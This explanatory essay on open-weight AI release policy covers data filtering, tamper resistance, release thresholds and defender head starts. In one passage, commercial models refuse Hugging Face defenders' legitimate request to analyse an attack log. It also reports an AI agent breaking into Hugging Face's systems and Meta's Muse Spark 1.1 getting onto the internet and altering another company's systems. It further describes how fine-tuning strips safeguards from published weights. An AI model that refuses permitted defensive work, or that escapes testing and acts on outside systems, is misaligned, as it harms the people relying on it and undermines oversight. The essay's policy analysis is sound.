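Even an early filter would probably protect less against hacking than against biological misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well on precise scientific facts because a model can learn them from only a few documents. Building an exploit depends much more on general skills, such as tracking how a program uses memory or working out why it crashed. A model learns these skills from millions of ordinary programming examples, and it would be a poor programmer without them.

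A model can also learn to hack without reading about it. It can learn by trial and error in a practice environment, and skills from ordinary programming tasks may carry over, as Z.ai said happened with GLM-5.3. The facts a hacker needs are often easy to supply later, because software makers publish notices about flaws and anyone can read open-source code. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate attack skills from the closely related skills defenders need.

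However, the two experiments also measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could recall facts, while Moonshot tested whether it could complete a whole job. Filtering might look less successful in biology if someone gave a filtered model the relevant papers and asked it to plan laboratory work. But a filter might do quite well at removing detailed knowledge that few programmers need, such as how a particular industrial control system works.

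Filtering also does little to prevent harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues found that models another team had trained on data without toxic text did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than ordinary models. The researchers suggest that this is because a model needs no precise knowledge to be abusive or to try to comply with a harmful request.

### Training a model to resist tampering

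Some researchers have tried to make protections harder to undo in models that have already learned something dangerous. One method is circuit breaking. Another is to simulate attacks during training so that the model learns to withstand them.

Papers on these methods often report that a model withstood thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. Casper and colleagues reviewed other researchers' attacks on the same kinds of defences and found that, as of March 2026, the best had lasted only several hundred training steps. Many failed within dozens. The difference is smaller than it looks, because each step normally uses several examples. At the 16 per step that O'Brien and colleagues used, several hundred steps would be several thousand examples, which is still short of the larger claims.

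One reason is that designers usually prepare a model for a narrow range of attacks, while attackers can try others. A defence can also look strong against one version of an attack but fail when someone changes the settings. The methods that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge or its fluency in writing. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk about this research, Casper admitted that it "hasn't been going so well". This judgement is more convincing because Casper has worked on such methods as well as on data filtering.

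Casper and colleagues suggested that resistance might last longer if developers built it in during the main training. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried something similar in *DETER*. They removed medical documents from the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, which make a model better at predicting text, they added one step that used some of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting medical documents.

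They then measured how much medical text each model needed before it could predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model. For models with about a billion weights, the results were:

| Protection | Medical text needed to catch up (tokens) |
|---|---|
| Filtering alone | 0.10 million |
| Filtering, then an "unlearning" method after training | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual words and phrases | 0.23 million |
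| Filtering plus suppression during training | 2.09 million |

Suppression was therefore about 20 times as durable as filtering alone, compared with 3 times in the smallest model. It reduced general ability only a little, though the filtered models were worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine, and suppression slightly widened that gap.

Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01 percent of the text the model had trained on. The models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted far more tokens, but predicting medical articles may be easier to relearn than answering factual questions, since a model can improve quickly just by picking up the style and vocabulary. When Glarou and Jaggi tested the models on medical questions after a longer attack, the suppressed model no longer had an advantage over the one with individual words and phrases removed. Glarou and Jaggi ran the attacks on their own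 method themselves, and outside researchers have often overturned results of this kind.

### Choosing before the model exists

The most durable protection is leaving material out of the training data, but a developer has to choose what to leave out before it knows what the finished model can do. This is a small version of Collingridge's dilemma. Testing the finished model may show what the developer should have left out, but by then the only sure fix is to train again.

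Removing too much is easier to correct than removing too little, though. A developer can add missing material through further training, or let users supply it, but has no reliable way to remove knowledge the model has already learned, even before publication. This is a good reason to filter out specialised material when in doubt, if few users need it, much as Arrow and Fisher's landowner should be reluctant to build. The reason is weaker for widely used material, because those who adapt the model would have to pay to restore it. Any method that lets honest users restore the material also helps attackers.

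The developer can also use worst-case tests of its previous model to decide what to leave out of the next one. Moonshot's approach of tracing a skill to its sources during training helps with this decision too, even though the removal came too late to affect that model much. But this works only for dangers that an earlier model has shown or that somebody has foreseen.

Some choices may be able to wait until training is under way. Glarou and Jaggi found that suppression was harder to undo when it began 60 percent of the way through the main training than when it began at the start. If this holds for large models, a developer could respond to a warning sign in an unfinished model without restarting training. However, the late start did more damage to other skills, and the filter in these experiments had been in place from the beginning.

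For biology, a developer can put a fairly durable protection in place before training, at low cost. No comparable protection exists yet for hacking, so a developer worried about it has to rely mainly on deciding whether and when to publish the weights.

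## Where should the threshold for release lie?

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs a release threshold, a level of dangerous capability above which it keeps the weights private. Companies that host their models also have thresholds, which determine what safeguards a model needs before customers can use it. Tse and colleagues argue that the threshold for open weights should be lower than the thresholds for hosted models.

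### Why open weights call for more caution

In the earlier worked example, publishing the weights brought benefits of 10 in each period and harm of 75 if the model was dangerous, so it was worthwhile on average only if the chance of danger was below about 13 percent. If the developer instead hosts the model, and its filters, monitoring and account bans prevent four-fifths of the harm, the harm falls to 15 and the developer can accept a chance of danger of up to 67 percent.

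The gap is much smaller if the host's safeguards are poor. If they prevent only a third of the harm, the threshold for hosting drops to 20 percent. Openness may also bring benefits of its own. If these raised the value of publication from 10 to 15, the threshold for open weights would rise to 20 percent. A lower threshold for open weights is a reasonable starting point, but a host that wants a much higher threshold should have to show that its safeguards work.

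Open weights also reach more kinds of people. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who rely on tools others have made, from skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams that can fully retrain a model, and well-resourced groups comparable to the original developer. A host can try to refuse some of these people, but all of them can get the model once its weights are published.

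The lower threshold that Tse and colleagues propose applies to a model's capability as released. A developer that has run worst-case tests has already counted part of the extra danger and shouldn't count it again, but it still needs a margin for the larger number of possible attackers, the lack of monitoring and training methods that people invent later.

### Four dimensions and three zones

Tse and colleagues note that nobody had yet set out risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models. The framework they wrote, which Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026, bases the threshold on four dimensions:

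- **deployment environment**: where people use the model, under what rules and with what oversight
- **threat source**: who or what could cause harm, including accidents
- **enabling capability**: what a well-resourced team could get the model to do
- **societal resilience**: how well society can withstand the harm and recover from it

The first three determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much of it society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when the risk exceeds what society can absorb. The same weights could therefore be too dangerous to publish this year and acceptable next year, once software companies have fixed the flaws the model can find.

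Tse and colleagues recommend combining the dimensions through an overall judgement rather than a formula, and they expect that developers with different attitudes to risk will reach different conclusions about the same model. This makes the framework adaptable, but it also makes it hard for an outsider to show that a developer has broken it.

The developer's judgement puts the model in one of three zones.

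| Zone | Risk | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even from altered versions | Publish the weights with documentation |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with protective measures | Open access in stages or restrict it |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend or postpone the release |

Open weights differ most from hosted models in the yellow zone. A host can manage a yellow model by checking customers' identities, screening requests and monitoring use, but these controls end once the weights are published. In practice, a yellow model isn't ready for unrestricted publication until more durable protections or a better-prepared society make it green.

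Letting only approved users download the weights, one of the yellow options, is riskier than it sounds because any user could leak a copy. Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers in 2023, and the weights were on the open internet about a week later.

A model can also turn out to be red after its release, even if the original file hasn't changed. For example, further training like Z.ai's could bring out new dangerous skills. Tse and colleagues admit that the wider ecosystem then has to respond, because nobody can reverse the release. They present the staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice, but they don't say which zone the model was in. Classifying it would have been a useful test of the framework, which Z.ai helped to write.

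### How the companies' frameworks treat weights

OpenAI and Meta use the same capability thresholds for open and hosted models, but make the tests harder for a model whose weights they might publish.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model is High in hacking if, for example, it can automatically find and exploit software flaws that matter in real operations. Before deploying such a model, OpenAI has to show that its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, which it defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage that runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Testing should include fine-tuning if OpenAI plans to release the weights, and releasing the weights of an existing model can require a new assessment.

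OpenAI describes three ways to protect a High model from malicious users: refusals that withstand attack, monitoring, and restricting access to trusted people. None of these is reliable once the weights are public. OpenAI would therefore struggle to justify publishing the weights of a High model, so in practice the threshold is lower for open models than for closed ones, although the stated threshold is the same.

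Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, revised in April 2026, works similarly. If Meta is considering an open release, it trains the model in the dangerous subject to estimate the upper limit of its abilities. For hacking, Meta starts with simple security challenges. The model passes this stage if its chance of solving a challenge within ten attempts stays below 75 percent in every category. Otherwise Meta provisionally rates it "high" and runs more realistic tests. This limit is stricter than it sounds, since a model that succeeds on 13 percent of independent attempts has a 75 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

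Under the 2025 version, Meta would not release a model rated "high". The 2026 revision allows Meta to deploy such a model if safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". It also makes the rating easier to reach. A model previously had to "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, but now it only has to "substantially contribute" to one, so more models will count as high-risk.

This is a sensible trade for a hosted model. For open weights, it depends on finding safeguards that survive retraining, and so far only filtering training data comes close, mainly in biology. One of Meta's illustrative standards is that a model should respond safely to at least 80 percent of dangerous biology requests, and to at least 40 percent when users try common tricks to get past its refusals. Neither figure would mean much for published weights, because attackers can retrain them. But Meta says that when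 it plans an open release, it considers attackers who can retrain the model. It will need to apply that rule strictly, since Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reports that the company plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market.

Anthropic and Google keep their most capable models hosted, and their frameworks have treated weights mainly as something to protect from theft. The reason given in Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, that people with the weights may be able to remove the safeguards, also applies to publication. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and supports mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, according to *Responsibility follows control* (2026), an essay by Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source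 web software Drupal.

Companies can rewrite these thresholds as their models approach them. In August 2026, after early signs that its Astra model might be Critical in hacking, OpenAI slowed some of its training and announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise its framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating, which the company had never given to a model before. A revision may well be an improvement. If it relaxes a threshold too far, a company that only hosts its model can tighten the threshold again, but a company that has already published the weights can apply the stricter threshold only to its next model.

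### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that debates about open weights should focus on marginal risk. They proposed specifying a threat, assessing how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences work, and then estimating what open models add and how easily defenders could respond.

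This is a good way to avoid blaming a new model for dangers that already exist, and it helps developers decide how much testing a release needs. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive tests for models that exceed the closed frontier and much lighter ones for models well below it.

Thinking Machines based its decision to release Inkling mainly on marginal risk. But it called a reassuring comparison with existing models "important but not sufficient", and also considered whether Inkling would make existing dangers more accessible, for example by being easier to customise.

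The difficulty comes when many developers apply the same rule one after another. Suppose a certain kind of attack succeeds 10 percent of the time with the best tools anyone can download, and a release is acceptable if it raises that rate by no more than 2 percentage points.

| Release | Success rate before | Success rate after | Total increase since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10% | 12% | 2 points |
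| 2nd | 12% | 14% | 4 points |
| 5th | 18% | 20% | 10 points |
| 10th | 28% | 30% | 20 points |
| 20th | 48% | 50% | 40 points |

Every release passes the test, but together they raise the attack's chance of success from 10 to 50 percent. A single release that raised it that much would have failed. Between June and November 2026, developers published GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. At that pace, twenty releases would take about two years, though not every release raises the baseline, and Inkling probably didn't.

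The baseline of available models never falls, because nobody can withdraw earlier releases. Better defences can still lower the success rate of attacks. If defenders cut that rate by 2 percentage points between each release and the next, it would never rise above 12 percent. The marginal-risk rule alone does not show when defenders are falling behind.

Comparing an open model with hosted ones makes the problem worse. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with its own hosted model o3, and Tse and colleagues also include proprietary models in the baseline. A host can later improve its filters or withdraw its model, but an open model stays available. So a hosted model should count towards the baseline only to the extent that people can misuse it despite its safeguards.

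### Fixed limits and regular reviews

A fixed limit would stop the series. If society decided that the success rate must not exceed 20 percent, the sixth release would break the limit, even though it adds no more than the first. OpenAI's framework uses a fixed baseline for biology, comparing the help a model gives novices with the help they could get from tools available in 2021. Meta similarly considers what attackers could do without any general-purpose AI. Neither test becomes easier to pass when a rival publishes a stronger model.

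The objection that a fixed limit is pointless once others have passed it is correct for a single release decision. If a rival has already published a model that raises the success rate to 30 percent, withholding one that would raise it to 22 percent protects nobody and deprives honest users of the model. This is the case in the worked example where a rival is certain to release an equivalent.

The limit still matters to whichever developer would be first to pass it. Developers also need to check that somebody has passed it, because two models with similar general ability can differ greatly in one dangerous skill, as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 did. If the limit rises whenever one developer ignores it, the least careful developer sets it for everyone.

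OpenAI has adopted a compromise. If another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but only if it rigorously confirms what happened, judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces it, and keeps its safeguards stronger than the other company's. These conditions would rarely justify publishing weights. If a rival has published a dangerous model, OpenAI could host a similar one with looser filters and still be more careful than the rival, but not if it published its own weights without any lasting protection.

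Regular reviews can also catch a rising baseline. Tse and colleagues recommend checking periodically whether the combined effect of many releases has changed where the threshold should be, and Meta reviews its framework at least once a year. But with ten releases a year, the success rate in the example could rise by 20 points between annual reviews. It would be safer to hold a review whenever the total increase since the last one reaches a set amount, such as 6 points.

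### When one developer is enough

A threshold also has to account for other developers' mistakes. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. This can happen even if every company is careful and well-meaning.

In a 2016 paper, Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. They imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. When any member of a group can act for everyone, the person who most overestimates the benefits tends to decide.

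The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose publishing a certain capability would really be worth −1 to society, but each lab has only a rough estimate of this. The estimates are right on average, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A lab that publishes whenever its estimate is above 0 will make this mistake 16 percent of the time. If five labs have the same capability and make independent estimates, the chance that at least one publishes is

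1 − 0.84⁵ ≈ 58%

Each lab would have to require an estimate of about 0.83 instead of 0 to bring this back to 16 percent. This stricter rule blocks very few good releases. The table shows how often different rules lead to publication when the release is harmful and when it is beneficial by the same amount.

| Rule | Release worth −1 | Release worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
| One lab decides, estimate above 0 | 16% | 84% |
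| Any of five labs, estimate above 0 | 58% | over 99% |
| Any of five labs, estimate above 0.83 | 16% | 98.5% |
| Majority of five labs | 3% | 97% |
| Average of the five estimates above 0 | 1% | 99% |
| All five labs must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

With five labs, a beneficial capability almost always gets released even under the stricter rule, because only one lab has to meet the higher threshold. A lab that is unsure can hold back and expect another to publish if the release is clearly a good idea. This assumes that one release brings most of the benefit, which is less true if the labs' models are good at different things.

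Pooling the estimates works better than raising the threshold for release. When the labs average their estimates, the errors partly cancel out, so they release fewer harmful models and still release nearly all the good ones. The labs would have to share the results of worst-case tests before any of them releases a model, but they wouldn't have to share the weights.

Real labs often use the same tests, so their errors overlap. Five labs with identical errors would behave like one lab, with a 16 percent chance of publishing the harmful model, and pooling their estimates wouldn't help. Labs also compete, and one that expects a rival to publish first may hurry, whatever its estimate. The curse is therefore a reason for caution and for sharing evidence, but nobody can work out the right threshold from the table.

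An agreement between governments could deal with both the errors and the rivalry. Hedlin argues that the United States and China would agree on common standards more easily if both had frontier open-weight models, because each would be giving up something comparable. If the United States has no such models, its proposals could look like an attempt to hold back China's industry.

### What the law requires

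The EU has the most developed rules. Its AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties unless they pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training uses more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. According to Tse and colleagues, the code expects developers of systemic-risk models, even those under an open licence, to carry out evaluations and adversarial testing, report serious incidents and protect against cyberattacks. Özcan and colleagues say the code emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the model, because monitoring a published model is so hard. Developers don't need a licence from the EU before publishing weights.

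The United States has no general federal requirement to test a model before release. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report on their risk assessments by the time they deploy a new frontier model. The law makes a developer's threshold public but lets the developer choose it. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance document in May to explain how it meets the California and EU requirements.

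The Trump administration also runs a voluntary safety review for AI models. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) writes that the programme is secretive but apparently excludes open-weight models. MacCarthy attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association. The campaign originally opposed a possible restriction on Chinese models, and MacCarthy thinks it went too far by also winning an exemption from review.

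If MacCarthy is right about the exclusion, the government reviews only the models whose developers can still correct mistakes. MacCarthy cites Meta's hosted Muse Spark 1.1, which got onto the internet during a security test because of an outside tester's error and altered another company's systems. Meta's plan to publish the weights of version 1.2 would be a poor reason to test it less thoroughly.

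Reviewing an open model before release can be useful even though users can remove its safeguards. The review can include worst-case tests, and the results can affect whether the developer publishes the weights. This is a stronger answer to people who call such reviews pointless than the one MacCarthy gives. He replies that people can also get around the safeguards of closed models, which is no reason to leave those safeguards out.

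China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues found in 2025 that the rules dealt mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with testing for unexpected capabilities. The rules govern services offered to the public in China, so they fit a chatbot better than a file downloaded abroad. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, has gone further in its guidance. According to Tse and colleagues, it wants developers and open-source communities to agree on shared safety rules, specify prohibited uses and tell users about the risks of a model they download.

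### How much evidence should it take to block a release?

None of these laws sets a level of capability above which publishing weights is illegal. Many supporters of open models think governments should be very reluctant to set one. By the time Buytaert wrote an essay carefully making the case for open weights, more than 230 companies and organisations had signed an industry letter defending them.

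Buytaert wants governments to regulate each participant for what it controls. Developers would be responsible for testing and release decisions, download platforms for showing where a model came from, product makers for what the model can access, and users for deliberate misuse. Buytaert compares this to car regulation, in which manufacturers certify that a vehicle meets safety standards and drivers need a licence. Governments would block publication only in rare cases, and would need clear evidence that the release would make a catastrophe much easier to cause than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger.

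There are good reasons to ask so much before restricting release. A ban that only shifts downloads to another country harms honest users without any benefit. Rules that only the largest labs can afford to meet could also protect those labs from competition without making anyone safer. The table of release rules also shows that if each of five authorities could block a release, and each judged as imperfectly as the labs, at least one would block a beneficial release 58 percent of the time.

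The requirement that blocking a release must help seems right, since it is the same consideration as whether a substitute exists. The demand for clear evidence of catastrophe is harder to defend, because evidence about a new model is usually weakest at release, which Buytaert accepts may be the last moment when anyone has meaningful control. If the harm in the worked example were ten times as great, the limit for publication would fall from a 13 percent chance of danger to 1.3 percent. A 2 percent chance would then be too high to justify publication, even though it is not clear evidence of danger.

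Buytaert's test also compares each release with what people can already use, so it has the same weakness as the marginal-risk rule. No single step in the rise from 10 to 50 percent made the attack "much easier". A government using this test would need to look at the combined effect of recent releases as well as the effect of the latest one.

Buytaert's standard applies to governments, which can force a company to keep its weights private. A developer can withhold its own model without proving anything. Governments could also act on less evidence when they propose milder restrictions. An indefinite ban on publication should require something close to the proof Buytaert wants, but a few weeks of mandatory outside testing is a much smaller burden and may produce the missing evidence. Z.ai's two-week delay before publishing GLM-5.3 suggests that a developer can tolerate a short wait, even in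 a fast-moving market.

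## Whom does withholding delay, and can defenders go first?

Z.ai withheld GLM-5.3's weights from everyone for two weeks, but some people had other ways to get a similar model. A foreign intelligence service might steal one, buy access to a hosted one through a middleman, or train its own. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used piece of free software probably can't do any of this. Withholding weights may therefore delay the volunteer longer than the intelligence service.

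Commey built a mathematical model to work out when this matters. It compares four policies for a developer that already has a useful but dangerous AI model:

- **controlled access**: keep the model hosted or otherwise restricted
- **defender-first window**: give it to selected defenders, then publish the weights after a set time
- **safeguarded open weights**: publish at once, with refusals and other default protections
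- **minimally restricted open weights**: publish at once with few protections or none

These policies affect three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as states and organised criminals, look for a substitute if they can't get the model. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are the many people and organisations that protect and repair software, from large companies to lone volunteers.

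### Who finds a substitute first

Commey assumes that defenders and sophisticated attackers each find a substitute at a random time, at a constant rate of λ per year, so the average wait is 1/λ years. The starting rates are 0.95 for attackers, an average wait of about 13 months, and 0.70 for defenders, an average wait of about 17 months. The rates for separate routes add up, so an attacker with a rate of 0.5 for theft and 0.45 for foreign releases has a total rate of 0.95.

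Later years count for less, at a discount rate ρ. While the developer withholds the weights, a group has the capability for this share of the discounted future:

λ / (λ + ρ)

With Commey's discount rate of 0.35 a year, the share is 73 percent for sophisticated attackers and 67 percent for defenders. The share rises with λ, the rate at which a group finds substitutes, so restriction favours attackers' access over defenders' if and only if attackers find substitutes faster.

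This alone doesn't justify publishing the weights, because publication also gives the model to people who would never have found a substitute. Commey's second result measures what each group gains. If having the model is worth *q* to a group, publishing it now raises the group's expected capability *t* years later by

*q* × e^(−λ*t*)

since e^(−λ*t*) is the chance that the group would still have had no substitute. The table shows the position after one year at Commey's starting rates, if opportunistic attackers almost never find a substitute.

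| Group | Chance of having a substitute anyway | Added by publication |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 61% | 39 points |
| Defenders | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunistic attackers | near 0% | nearly 100 points |

Publication gives defenders more new access than it gives sophisticated attackers, but opportunistic attackers gain the most. This ranking can change if the model is more useful to one group than to another. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but get five times as much use out of the model. After a year, publication has added slightly more to the attackers' capability than to the defenders'.

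Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that privately run AI agents could help criminals with many tasks at once, from breaking into a network to spreading through it, and that no single difficult task holds back most of the criminal economy. If so, a model well below the frontier could help many ordinary criminals even if it offers nothing new to a spy agency.

The case for release is stronger when the attacker already has an equivalent model, because withholding then does nothing to hinder that attacker and may deprive defenders of a tool. Something like this happened in July 2026, when an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI traced the intrusion mainly to an internal research model that it had been testing with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face's staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the commercial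 models they tried first refused because the requests contained real attack commands. The staff completed the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own machines.

The refusals delayed the defenders during an emergency. But Commey points out that the case doesn't show that publishing more weights would have prevented the attack, or that defenders need *public* weights. Commey suggests that a host could offer an emergency mode to responders it has identified in advance, or an operator could keep an approved model on its own machines without anyone publishing it.

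### How far the answer depends on the assumptions

Commey then adds opportunistic misuse, permanent losses and the benefits of access, and calculates which policy leaves society best off. At the starting values, the defender-first window narrowly beats safeguarded open weights, with controlled access well behind and minimally restricted weights last.

The calculated best window is 1.72 years, but Commey warns against treating this as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum the calculation allowed. The window is also much longer than the 13 months sophisticated attackers need on average to find a substitute. Much of its value in this case must therefore come from something other than a head start, such as keeping the weights from opportunistic attackers for longer.

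Commey tested how much the ranking depends on the inputs by varying thirteen of them together and finding the best policy at each of 2,048 points spread across the chosen ranges. Commey then repeated the test with narrower and wider ranges.

| Policy | Best at, main ranges | Best at, wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | 23.7% |
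| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% | 10.6% |

With the narrower ranges, controlled access was best at only 7.7 percent of the points. Its share grew fourfold just because Commey considered more extreme values. Commey assumed the ranges instead of estimating them from data, so these percentages are not the chances that a policy is right. Nobody has measured how long sophisticated attackers need to find a substitute, how long defenders need to turn access into working protection, or how many new attackers a public release would create.

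Controlled access won at 2.5 percent of the points in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse and at 38.2 percent in the highest quarter. The speed of sophisticated attackers mattered less, with the share for controlled access falling from 25.3 percent in the slowest quarter to 12.9 percent in the fastest. In this model, the number of amateurs a release would equip matters at least as much as whether hostile states will catch up anyway, which debates about open weights often focus on.

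### The odds of a head start

A defender-first window gives defenders a head start only if they have protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights. Let *m* be the rate at which defenders deploy protection, *a* the rate at which attackers find substitutes and *t* the length of the window in years. The probability that defenders finish in a brief moment d*s* at time *s* is *m*e^(−*ms*)d*s*, and the probability that attackers still have no substitute is e^(−*as*). Multiplying the two and adding up every moment from 0 to *t* gives the chance of success:

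*m* / (*m* + *a*) × (1 − e^(−(*m* + *a*)*t*))

The first part is the chance that defenders would win a race with no deadline, and the second part lowers that chance to account for the deadline.

For illustration, suppose *m* is 2.5, Commey's starting value, so deployment takes about five months on average. Suppose also that *a* is 2.2, for an average of five and a half months, the middle of the lag AISI measured for hacking. A two-week window then has about a 9 percent chance of success, and even an unlimited window has only about a 53 percent chance. The table includes other deployment speeds.

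| Average time to deploy | 2 weeks | 3 months | 6 months | No deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4% | 17% | 25% | 31% |
| About 5 months | 9% | 37% | 48% | 53% |
| About 2.5 months | 17% | 58% | 68% | 69% |
| 2 weeks | 61% | 92% | 92% | 92% |

If every flaw or organisation has the same odds, each figure is also the share of defensive work people can expect to finish in time.

Faster deployment often helps defenders more than a longer window. With a six-month window and an average deployment time of five months, removing the deadline raises the defenders' chance of success by only 5 percentage points, while halving the deployment time raises it by 20. In a two-week window, the attackers' speed hardly matters because few defenders finish that quickly. The defenders' chance is about 9 percent whether *a* is 0.95 or 2.2.

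These numbers are only illustrations. The lag between public models is only a rough guide to how long an attacker needs, since a spy might steal a model sooner and a criminal might take months to learn to use one. Constant rates are also unrealistic because they imply that defenders could finish on the first day, before anyone could have tested a fix, and that attackers could find a substitute the day after a breakthrough.

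Attackers might instead get nothing until a rival publishes its weights on a particular day. GLM-5.3's weights came out 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If that release had been the attackers' first opportunity, defenders who needed five months on average would have had a 62 percent chance of finishing first, compared with 45 percent under Commey's formula.

### GPT-2 and release by size

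In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually convincing text for its time. The company feared people would use it for spam and false news, so it published only a small version at first. It then released larger versions in stages, and the largest, with 1.5 billion weights, came out 264 days after the announcement.

OpenAI and outside researchers used the time to study how convincing people found the text and to build programs to detect it. But about six months after the announcement, two computer scientists published their own copy of the full-sized model, so the delay had partly failed before it ended. When OpenAI released the last version, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. That could mean the delay worked, or that the danger had been small from the start.

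OpenAI found a way to release weights gradually, by starting with a smaller, less capable model. Each release is still irreversible, though a mistake with a small model will probably do less harm. The method works less well if a dangerous skill appears only in the largest version, because releasing the smaller ones would not reveal it.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 partners hosted access to Mythos Preview without publishing its weights. They were the launch partners of Project Glasswing and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software.

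Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May 22, describes large gains for partners that checked their own software. Cloudflare, which runs internet services for other companies, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model.

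Progress was much slower for open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects with Mythos Preview, which flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them serious. People then had to check whether the flaws were real. Of the 1,752 they had checked among those rated serious, 1,587 were genuine, but only 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated.

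Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75 of them, or 14 percent. Across all severities, they had patched 97 of 1,596, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

The security company VulnCheck has followed Anthropic's public record since then. The September figures come from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), and the November figures come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

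| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found in open-source software | Recorded as fixed |
|---|---|---|
| May 22 | 23,019 | 97 |
| Early September | 26,153 | 202 |
| Early November | 37,966 | 217 |

On these figures, maintainers had fixed only 0.6 percent of the flaws by November. This measure is unfair to them, because they can't fix a flaw that nobody has reported to them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported in October that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. VulnCheck counts 7,349 findings that Anthropic had made public by November, and the 217 fixes are about 3 percent of those.

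The record also leaves out most of what the partners did. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) checks VulnCheck's criticism against Anthropic's data and explains that the record doesn't count flaws that companies such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Mozilla's 271 fixes alone exceed the total in the table.

Even so, Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings between September and November and recorded only 15 more fixes. In May it had explained the low number of fixes partly by saying that most reports were still early in the 90 days that maintainers normally get before a flaw becomes public. By November this no longer applied to the first reports. Anthropic had also said that it misses fixes maintainers don't announce, which may still explain part of the gap. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier called the data "fishy" and objected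 that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without the details. Anthropic withholds them because publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers. This is true, but withholding the details leaves outsiders unable to check most of the programme's results.

The head start was also short compared with the normal process for repairing software. By convention, someone who finds a flaw waits up to 90 days for a fix, then about 45 more for users to install it. A flaw found on Glasswing's first day could therefore take about 135 days to go through this process, and GLM-5.3's weights were public after 143 days. If a partner found a flaw after the second week and it took the full 135 days, it would still have been in the process when the weights came out.

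According to Anthropic, serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only the patched flaws, and most of the reported ones were still open. Once a patch is out, users still have to install it, which WannaCry's victims had not done. A published patch also reveals the flaw it repairs, and GLM-5.3 has since turned several Firefox patches into working attacks.

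Glasswing probably gave large companies useful time to fix their own products, although outsiders can't measure how much. Customers of another Anthropic product used a less capable model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code. Open-source projects benefited much less because they lacked people to check reports and write fixes. Another few months might not have helped them much unless someone paid for that work.

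Anthropic seems to have recognised this. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that the company would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them. In October, Anthropic began offering free scans to open-source projects that ask for them. VulnCheck complains that this service leaves more of the checking to maintainers. The developers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

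The June announcement also predicted that many other AI companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months and might release them without adequate safeguards. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights less than three months later. Defenders who had planned for at least six more months had much less time, although one company's release doesn't disprove a forecast about many companies.

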